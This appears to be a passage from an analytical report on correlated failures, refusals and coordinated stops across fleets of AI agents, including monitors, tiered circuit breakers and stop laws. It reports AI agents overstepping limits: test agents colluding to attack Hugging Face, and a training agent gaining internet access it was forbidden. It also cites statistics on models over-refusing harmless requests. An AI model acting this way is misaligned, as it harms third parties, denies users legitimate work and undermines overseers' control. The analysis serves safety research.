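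Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, said that some of them had described the work inaccurately. The original paper concluded only that several versions may still be better than one, but less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts.

### The same test with AI coding agents

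*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. It used five agent programs, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests.

On a million further tests, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened about 115 times. Most of the faulty programs made mistakes in the same two parts of the task. Many of them drew a circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contained the points, which is sometimes a different circle.

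Using a different agent program made only a modest difference. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 55% of pairs from different agent programs (87 of 158) failed on exactly the same tests, compared with 65% of pairs from the same agent program (34 of 52).

A majority vote still helped. On average, single programs failed 387 tests and groups of three failed 131. But one very poor program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and two better programs can easily outvote it. Voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three members share, and the worst groups failed 419 tests.

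Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 problems. Majority votes among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the expected gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt, which suggests that rewriting an agent's instructions would help much less than changing its model.

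Both experiments concern errors in code. A refusal is a different kind of decision, and a provider can deliberately make its model more or less cautious.

### How often providers refuse the same requests

*FalseReject* (2025) compares refusals by seven models on requests meant to reveal excessive caution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the requests that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of those that Claude refused. How far these rates exceed chance depends on each model's overall refusal rate. A 67% overlap would be close to chance if Claude refused 60% of all the requests, but strong evidence of correlation if Claude refused only 10%.

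Refusal rates can also differ greatly between providers. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test with biological research prompts, three Anthropic models each refused about a third of the harmless prompts, and a fourth, Opus 4.7, refused 77%. The median for other American providers' models was 1.7%. If a biology laboratory divided its agents between Opus 4.6 and a model with that median rate, at most 1.7% of such prompts would stop both groups, because the second model would answer the rest.

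Safety classifiers agree more often than they would by chance, but far from perfectly. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compares three of them on answers that models wrote using retrieved documents. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that included ShieldGemma. Llama Guard flagged 14% of answers on average and WildGuard 20%. At those rates, a kappa of 0.66 means both flagged about 12% of answers, compared with 3% if they were independent. Some of those answers were presumably harmful, so the overlap includes correct decisions as well as shared false positives.

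All these tests used single prompts or answers, not agents partway through a task. The experiment by Li and colleagues with planted documents found an average correlation of about 0.28 between pairs of models. It is closer to the case of a common signal reaching many agents, but it used text designed to cause refusals. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents from different providers halt on the same harmless event, which an operator would most need to know before paying for a second model.

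### A fleet split between two models

Suppose half of the 10,000 agents in the earlier calculations run one model and half run another. Each model's safeguards respond to a signal that appears about once every 1,000 hours and stops 80% of that model's agents. The largest joint stop depends on how many of these signals affect both models. The table excludes agents that stop independently of these signals.

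| Signals that affect both models | 4,000 agents stop | 8,000 agents stop | Chance of an 8,000-agent stop within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Every three weeks | Once in 114 years | 1% |
| Half | Every six weeks | Every 12 weeks | 99% |
| All | Never | Every six weeks | Over 99.9% |

In every row, the same total number of agents stop over a year on average, but the stops differ in size and frequency. If the models share half their signals, the largest stops become half as frequent, but one will almost certainly still happen within a year. To keep the chance of an 8,000-agent stop below 10% a year, the models could share only about 1% of their signals. That seems unlikely, given how much different models' mistakes overlap in the coding experiments.

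Splitting the fleet can still be worthwhile, because a large stop often does more than twice the harm of one half its size. The five reviewers in the earlier example needed 160 hours to clear 8,000 requests and would need 80 hours to clear 4,000. The smaller surge causes about a quarter of the waiting, because half as many requests each wait about half as long. If the models share no signals, surges come twice as often, but total waiting still falls by about half. If they share half their signals, total waiting falls by about a quarter.

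An uneven split helps less. If one model has 90% of the agents, a signal that affects only that model still stops 7,200.

### Whether to limit dependence on one model

Nagaraj and Lee want to limit shared dependence on any single foundation model before something goes wrong, because monitoring cannot remove a risk that the whole fleet shares. They add that a larger fleet is a more attractive target if the attacker's gain grows with the number of agents while the cost of the attack stays the same. Dividing the fleet between two models would reduce the gain from each attack, provided that the same attack does not work on both.

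They argue that firms whose systems can infect one another will invest too little in prevention without intervention, because part of the benefit goes to others, and they see this as a case for regulation. The same probably applies to investment in diversity, because most of the harm from a joint stop falls on people other than the operator.

Ross and colleagues found that capable models behaved similarly in their trading tests, and conclude that diversifying across providers cannot alone eliminate the risk from correlated errors. But about half of a single model's variance averaged out across the different models, which is a substantial benefit.

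The two positions are compatible. A limit on any one model's share would reduce the damage from a withdrawal or a faulty update. It would help much less against false news that every agent reads, or an error code from the only payment service available. A regulator would therefore need to know which kind of event causes most of the harm, and the record of joint stops is still too short to tell.

### What diversity costs

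An operator with three models, two classifiers and four agent programs has 24 combinations to test. An update to one model affects eight of them. Ghanem says that operators also need to remeasure the independence between systems after every model update.

More providers also give an attacker more choice. Suppose one provider's classifier misses 1% of harmful requests and another's misses 5%. Someone who wants help with a crime will use the second provider, or try both. The weaker classifier then largely determines what misuse gets through.

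An operator can reduce this problem by running both classifiers on every request, but it has to decide what to do when they disagree. If each wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, the results are:

| Rule | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Block if either classifier objects | 0.05% | 2% |
| Block only if both object | 6% | 0.01% |

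Correlated errors would reduce the benefit of each rule. The first rule also exposes every agent that uses it to faults in either classifier, so adding a second classifier this way can make joint stops more frequent.

Different safeguards also treat people inconsistently. *xList-Hate* (2026), a paper on detecting hate speech, notes that language models often disagree markedly about the same content. Two charities could ask their agents to summarise the same abusive letters, and only one might get a summary. This is hard to justify to the charity whose agent refuses. But if every provider's safeguards wrongly refused the request, neither charity could get a summary from any of them.

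### A different model only for the fallback

An operator can avoid some of these drawbacks by using one model for daily work and switching to a different provider's model only when the first one stops. Customers then get consistent treatment on ordinary days, and the operator has to test one extra route instead of 24 combinations.

Knight and Leveson give the example of the Airbus A310, on which two different programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. The system disconnected if the programs' outputs differed by too much, which was acceptable because backup procedures allowed the aircraft to fly on and land safely. The second program made it possible to detect a problem, but the passengers' safety then depended on this fallback.

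A different model is most useful as a fallback when the first one has been withdrawn, since the second provider's model still works if it has enough capacity. It is less useful after a mistaken refusal. Based on the overlap figures in *FalseReject*, GPT-4.5 would have answered only about 23% of the requests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have answered about 33% of those that GPT-4.5 refused.

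Automatic switching after a refusal is also a security risk, because an attacker whose request the first model refuses gets another attempt with the second. It would be safer to switch automatically when a model is unavailable, but to have a person or a fixed rule check the task before switching when a safeguard has refused it.

The fallback may also depend on the same cloud company as the main model. Suppose each model is unavailable 1% of the time. If the causes are independent, both are unavailable 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each model's downtime comes from a shared cloud, both are unavailable about 0.11% of the time. Two services with different brands may even run on the same model, and withdrawing that model would then stop both.

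Testing will not reveal every such connection. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failures must be extremely rare, experiments cannot establish that program versions fail independently. An operator can at least ask its suppliers which model and cloud the fallback uses, and test whether the fallback still works when access to the main provider is switched off.

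## When a fleet should stop all at once

Dividing a fleet between models or staggering its triggers keeps some agents working when others stop, which is a drawback if the agents still working are dangerous. For example, a provider that discovers its model is leaking customers' records wants every copy to stop, ideally within the same minute.

### A fault that every copy has

A fault in the model's weights is present in every agent that runs on them, including agents that have not yet done anything wrong. If the provider stops only the agents that have misbehaved, the rest may misbehave too as soon as they encounter the same situation.

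Partial stops help least when a single agent can do serious damage. Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a 0.1% chance per hour of deleting a customer's database, so the fleet deletes about ten databases an hour. If the provider stops 99% of the agents, the remaining 100 still have a 63% chance of deleting at least one database in the next ten hours.

Which agents need to stop depends on where the fault is. If it is in an instruction template that 2,000 of a fleet's 10,000 agents share, the other 8,000 can keep working. Early in an incident, though, nobody may know the cause, and it can be sensible to stop every agent and then let the unaffected ones resume once they are identified.

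Trouble can also spread too fast for anyone to deal with agents one at a time. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments were in contact with one another, and 700 joined the attack. More than 50 were in contact within a few hours of the first message, and hundreds joined the attack within hours of its start. Reviewing all 1,200 agents for ten minutes each would have taken one person 200 hours.

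Stopping only the internal OpenAI model that carried out most of the activity would not have been quite enough, because GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of it. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so it provides no evidence on whether stopping both together would have worked. OpenAI also had to realise that the agents were its own. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*).

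### How OpenAI stopped its own agents

After the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each kind of work separately before allowing it to resume. It reported great cost and delays to its research.

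OpenAI also introduced a rule for future alarms. When its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

On 20 September, an agent in a training run gained limited internet access it was not meant to have. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped. Staff stopped the run manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

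OpenAI then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. (Inference means running a model after training.) This wider stop was reasonable because one agent's behaviour had exposed a gap in the network controls, and stopping only that agent's run would not have protected other runs that relied on the same controls.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI counted 11 days from the start of the pause. In the meantime, OpenAI used teams of agents to look for other weaknesses in its research environments and fixed what they found.

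OpenAI resumed training and internal inference on 1 October, so the pause seems to have mainly affected its own research. A provider that stops its customers' agents disrupts thousands of firms that had no part in the decision. OpenAI's pause shows that a developer will sometimes accept a disruptive stop, but it is weak evidence that one would stop a large commercial fleet as readily.

### Refusal as a check on power

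A joint stop can also prevent harm when the model works properly but the danger comes from the person giving the orders. A president who wants to jail the opposition needs police officers, clerks and guards, and the plan fails if enough of them refuse. If agents did most of that work, the plan could succeed even if those people refused, unless the agents refused too.

Anthropic has tried to build such refusals into its model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and says that it plays a crucial role in training. In a blog post, Belshaw paraphrases a passage from it as saying that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks it to, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful demonstrators.

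Copies trained on the same document should tend to refuse the same orders. Whether that makes them a better check than people depends on how reliably they refuse. Suppose an order needs at least 800 of 1,000 workers:

| Chance that any one worker refuses | Order fails if 1,000 people decide independently | Order fails if 1,000 copies always decide alike |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost never | 10% of the time |
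| 30% | Almost always | 30% of the time |
| 95% | Almost always | 95% of the time |

If people mostly obey, identical copies are the better check, because there is some chance that they all refuse. But if 30% of people would refuse, independent people block the order almost every time, while the copies all carry it out 70% of the time. Real officials influence one another, so they are not fully independent either, but the table still suggests that uniform refusal is a good safeguard only if the model almost always refuses such orders.

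Agents are also easier to replace than people. If one model refuses an order, the person who gave it can start 1,000 agents on another model within minutes, while hiring 1,000 new police officers would take months. Refusal therefore works as a check only if every suitable model refuses. This is an argument against relying on diversity here, since a wider choice of models makes it more likely that one will obey.

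The main objection is that uniform refusal gives one developer a veto. Suppose a parliament lawfully postpones local elections after a flood, and the model has learned to treat postponed elections as a sign of a coup. If every election office uses agents on that model, none of the agents will send out notices of the postponement. Even if the developer was right to train its model to be suspicious, voters didn't choose it to decide which laws are legitimate.

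A writer in Lawfare raises a similar concern about Anthropic's use of the word "constitution". A constitution normally limits a ruler's power to protect the ruled, and the writer asks where a company gets the authority to issue one. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published by the California Law Review, argues that Anthropic's constitution does not govern the version of Claude that the company supplies to the US Department of Defense. If so, the comparison with a soldier does not apply to the department's agents.

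The article also reports that Anthropic itself refused when the department insisted in February 2026 on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, partly because the company would not allow fully autonomous weapons. Many people may be glad that it refused, but they might not want a company they trust less to have the same power, especially since whoever controls a developer can retrain its model. A single update could then make every copy obey orders it had previously refused, while no government can bring about the same change in 1,000 officers overnight.

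The veto is weaker if the agents only decline and people can still do the work. In the flood example, election staff could send the notices themselves if they still knew how. So it seems reasonable to want every agent to refuse flagrant abuses, such as firing on demonstrators, and to leave disputed cases to courts and officials. The developer still has to decide which abuses count as flagrant.

### Stopping at once or over several hours

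A provider may also have to choose between a joint stop and a gradual one when nobody is abusing power. Suppose it receives an alarm about its model and decides to stop all *N* agents, either at once or evenly over *T* hours. In a gradual stop, each agent runs for an extra *T*/2 hours on average, so the fleet runs for an extra *NT*/2 agent-hours. If the alarm has probability *π* of being true, and each agent does harm *h* per hour when it is true, the expected harm from the delay is *πhNT*/2.

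A gradual stop causes less disruption. If stopping one agent on its own costs *d*, then *N* separate stops cost *Nd*. Stopping them together costs *D(N)*, which is usually more because the stopped tasks compete for the same help, as the robotaxis did in San Francisco's blackout. The provider should stop the fleet at once if:

πhNT/2 > D(N) − Nd

Take a fleet of 10,000 agents that the provider could stop over eight hours. Separate stops would cost $10 each, or $100,000 in all, and a joint stop would cost $300,000. In one case, the agents may be leaking customer records. In the other, they are probably putting wrong tax codes on some invoices. (All of these numbers are invented.)

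| | Leaked customer records | Wrong tax codes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the alarm is true | 20% | 90% |
| Harm per agent-hour if it is true | $50 | $0.50 |
| Expected harm from stopping over eight hours | $400,000 | $18,000 |
| Extra disruption from stopping at once | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Cheaper way to stop | At once | Over eight hours |

A possible leak justifies stopping the whole fleet at once, even though the alarm is probably false, because a leak would do so much harm. A gradual stop would be better only if the chance of a leak were below 10%. For the tax codes, a gradual stop is better even if the alarm is certainly true.

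The rule only compares two ways of stopping and assumes that the provider should stop. With the tax codes, a gradual stop costs $118,000 in disruption and expected harm, while leaving the agents running costs an expected $4,500 an hour. If engineers can repair the fault within about 26 hours, they should leave the fleet running. With the leak, a joint stop is worthwhile if the repair would take more than three hours.

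### What can change the answer

The harm may grow while the provider is still stopping agents. In the attack on Hugging Face, the number of agents taking part rose into the hundreds within hours. If *h* doubles every hour, a gradual stop over eight hours does about 16 times as much harm as the formula gives. Even a low-cost fault like the wrong tax codes would then have an expected harm of about $290,000, enough to justify stopping the whole fleet at once.

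A larger fleet does not automatically strengthen the case for a joint stop. If all the stopped tasks join one queue for help, the total waiting time grows roughly with the square of their number. In the leak example, doubling the fleet to 20,000 agents would double the harm from an eight-hour delay but quadruple the extra disruption from a joint stop, making the two choices equally harmful. However, the larger fleet may also take twice as long to stop gradually without overloading anyone. The harm from the delay would then quadruple too, and a joint stop would still be less harmful.

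A gradual stop also gives engineers time to find out whether the alarm is true. Suppose they find out after four hours, when half the fleet is still running. They can then leave that half running if the alarm is false, or stop it at once if the alarm is true. Assuming again that extra disruption grows with the square of the number stopped, this option reduces the advantage of an immediate joint stop in the leak example from $200,000 to $70,000. If they find out after two hours, the gradual stop is cheaper by about $60,000. Faster diagnosis can therefore save more than a better stop button, which supports OpenAI's decision to allow 30 minutes for investigation.

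Providers will rarely know *π* or *h* accurately, so the formula is most useful for showing which facts matter. Providers also have reasons to weigh the losses and harms differently from the people affected. Customers lose money when their agents stop, and strangers may suffer if the agents continue, but the provider's own losses depend on its contracts and reputation. Writing the rule down before an incident would make it harder for a provider to adjust the numbers to suit itself.

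### Stops with several levels

A provider can sometimes reduce the harm without stopping the agents entirely. In the leak example, it could first remove the agents' ability to send files outside their firms, if it controls that tool. The agents could still read and draft letters while engineers investigated. OpenAI's September pause covered training, evaluation and the use of tools, but still allowed its most capable models to answer questions without tools.

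In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a broader system of layered controls. They consider the possibility that many limited agents could together achieve general intelligence that none of them has alone. Under their proposal, such agents would trade with one another in controlled markets with four layers of protection: market design, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation. People would also check outputs such as financial transactions before they affected the outside world.

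A tiered circuit breaker would fit into such a market. After a few alarms, it could limit each agent's spending. If the alarms continued, it could suspend payments between firms, then halt the agents on the suspected model, and close the whole market only as a last resort. Each level would need its own trigger and its own condition for reopening.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that layers of safeguards give robust protection only if their failures are largely uncorrelated. A monitor's failures may be correlated with those of the agents it watches if they all run on the same model. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If the defending agents belong to the faulty fleet, they may overlook the fault, and a joint stop would switch them off as well. The final stop mechanism should therefore be an ordinary program that doesn't depend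 on a model.

### A kill switch for financial markets

Financial regulators are considering whether markets need a similar mechanism. In the speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) warned that agents could make markets more volatile if they respond alike to the same triggers. She said trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

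The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to simulate how trading agents come to act as a herd. Breeden said the work could also explore whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch, which would restrict or halt all trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* accurately describes kill switches as under consideration, but Breeden did not propose a specific rule in her speech. On 30 September, after that speech, Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* that Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, wanted a kill switch before regulation. In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined how markets could be affected when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business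 Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

If agents on a faulty model do 60% of the trading in a share and only they stop, the other traders are left with a much thinner market, in which one large sale could move the price sharply. A market-wide stop avoids this because nobody can trade, but it also prevents a pension fund from selling shares to pay its members.

Breeden also asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme allows, and whether key firms should have completely separate backup systems. She was discussing cyberattacks, but such backups would also reduce *D(N)*, the harm from a joint stop. A regulator would find it easier to stop a bank's faulty agents if customers could still withdraw cash through another bank.

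### Harm that no stop can undo

Even a perfect stop mechanism may act too late. In chapter 4 of their paper, Nagaraj and Lee analyse guardrails and circuit breakers that work while agents are running. They conclude that when an irreversible event can affect the whole system, the probability of eventually leaving the safe state is the same under every such policy and depends only on the *hazard rate*, the rate at which irreversible events occur.

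For example, if the hazard rate is constant at 1% a year, the chance of at least one irreversible event in ten years is

1 − e^(−0.01 × 10) ≈ 9.5%

If the runtime controls cannot affect the hazard rate, faster alarms and better kill switches do not change this figure. Removing the agents' ability to take the irreversible action would lower it. A bank could do this by giving its agents no way to make payments it cannot recall.

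The result depends on an assumption that Nagaraj and Lee call *commit-exogeneity*. Their first chapter similarly assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. That assumption would not fit a bank that holds every large payment for an hour, because the bank can cancel the payment during that hour, even if it cannot reverse it afterward.

The theorem also concerns the first departure from safety, but a stop after that may still prevent further harm. If one agent has deleted a database, stopping the fleet will not restore it but may save the other 9,999 customers' databases. The decision rule above counts only this later harm. Nagaraj and Lee are right that stopping cannot replace prevention, but their result doesn't justify running a fleet without a way to stop it.

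They also find that adding monitors does not help detect a fault that every monitor misses. Whether the provider has ten monitors or a thousand, it gets no alarm on which to base a joint stop.

### What the law requires

Few laws specify how to stop AI agents. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, surveyed 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping. None fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

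The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or equivalent that lets people interrupt them and brings them to a halt in a "safe state". A Korean law provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. The US Congress has not created a federal system for stopping AI, although a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced there in July 2026. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". According to Perez, state AI laws impose duties such as reporting and assessment but give no one the power to halt a system.

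The words "safe state" are the closest these provisions come to recognising that stopping can do harm. A robotaxi might be in a safe state once it has parked at the kerb, and a travel agent's program once it has released any unpaid seats. But Perez notes that the law rarely specifies what counts as safe. The phrase also describes only one system. A thousand agents could each halt in a safe state and still leave their operators with too much unfinished work to handle.

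Perez uses the red stop button beside an escalator to illustrate the two ways a stop can fail. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator near Boston, and people passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the button. He died ten days later. But pressing the button without cause can injure other riders, so a good rule has to consider both dangers. A rule for stopping agents has to do the same, and stopping them is riskier because no passer-by can see what they are doing.

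Perez examined about 1,400 reported incidents to learn how often anyone stops harmful AI, and kept 1,213 of them. The analysis found no stop in about 80% of these. Where someone could have stopped an AI agent but did not, the missing element was usually technical capacity, while for economic and informational harms it was usually legal authority. Two language models from different companies classified the incidents, but such models often make the same mistakes, so some errors may have gone undetected.

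Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agentic system at every point where a halt is possible, along with emergency powers over the infrastructure. This ability is needed at several points because stopping the system at one may leave the activity running elsewhere. If a provider withdraws a model, for example, an agent's program may automatically switch to another provider's model and continue the harmful task. The operator would then have to stop the program, or a payment service would have to reject its payments.

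Stopping a whole fleet can conflict with the usual advice on fallbacks. An operator wants its agents to keep working when they lose a model, as many had to when the US government's order took Fable 5 offline, but someone trying to stop a dangerous task wants the work to end. Whoever sends a stop order could specify whether the reason is the model or the task. The program may then move work from a faulty model to another one, but every fallback should refuse a harmful task. The program can rely on the stated reason only if it can verify who sent the order, since text on a web page can halt harmless agents along with malicious ones.

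Restarting a fleet needs rules as well. Perez points out that existing provisions on stopping AI almost entirely omit this step, although Fable 5 and Mythos 5 returned in stages. After its July incident, OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work when it moved research to more secure systems. In a commercial fleet, a hospital's agents might need to return before an advertising firm's, and the provider would need a list of these priority deployments before stopping the fleet.
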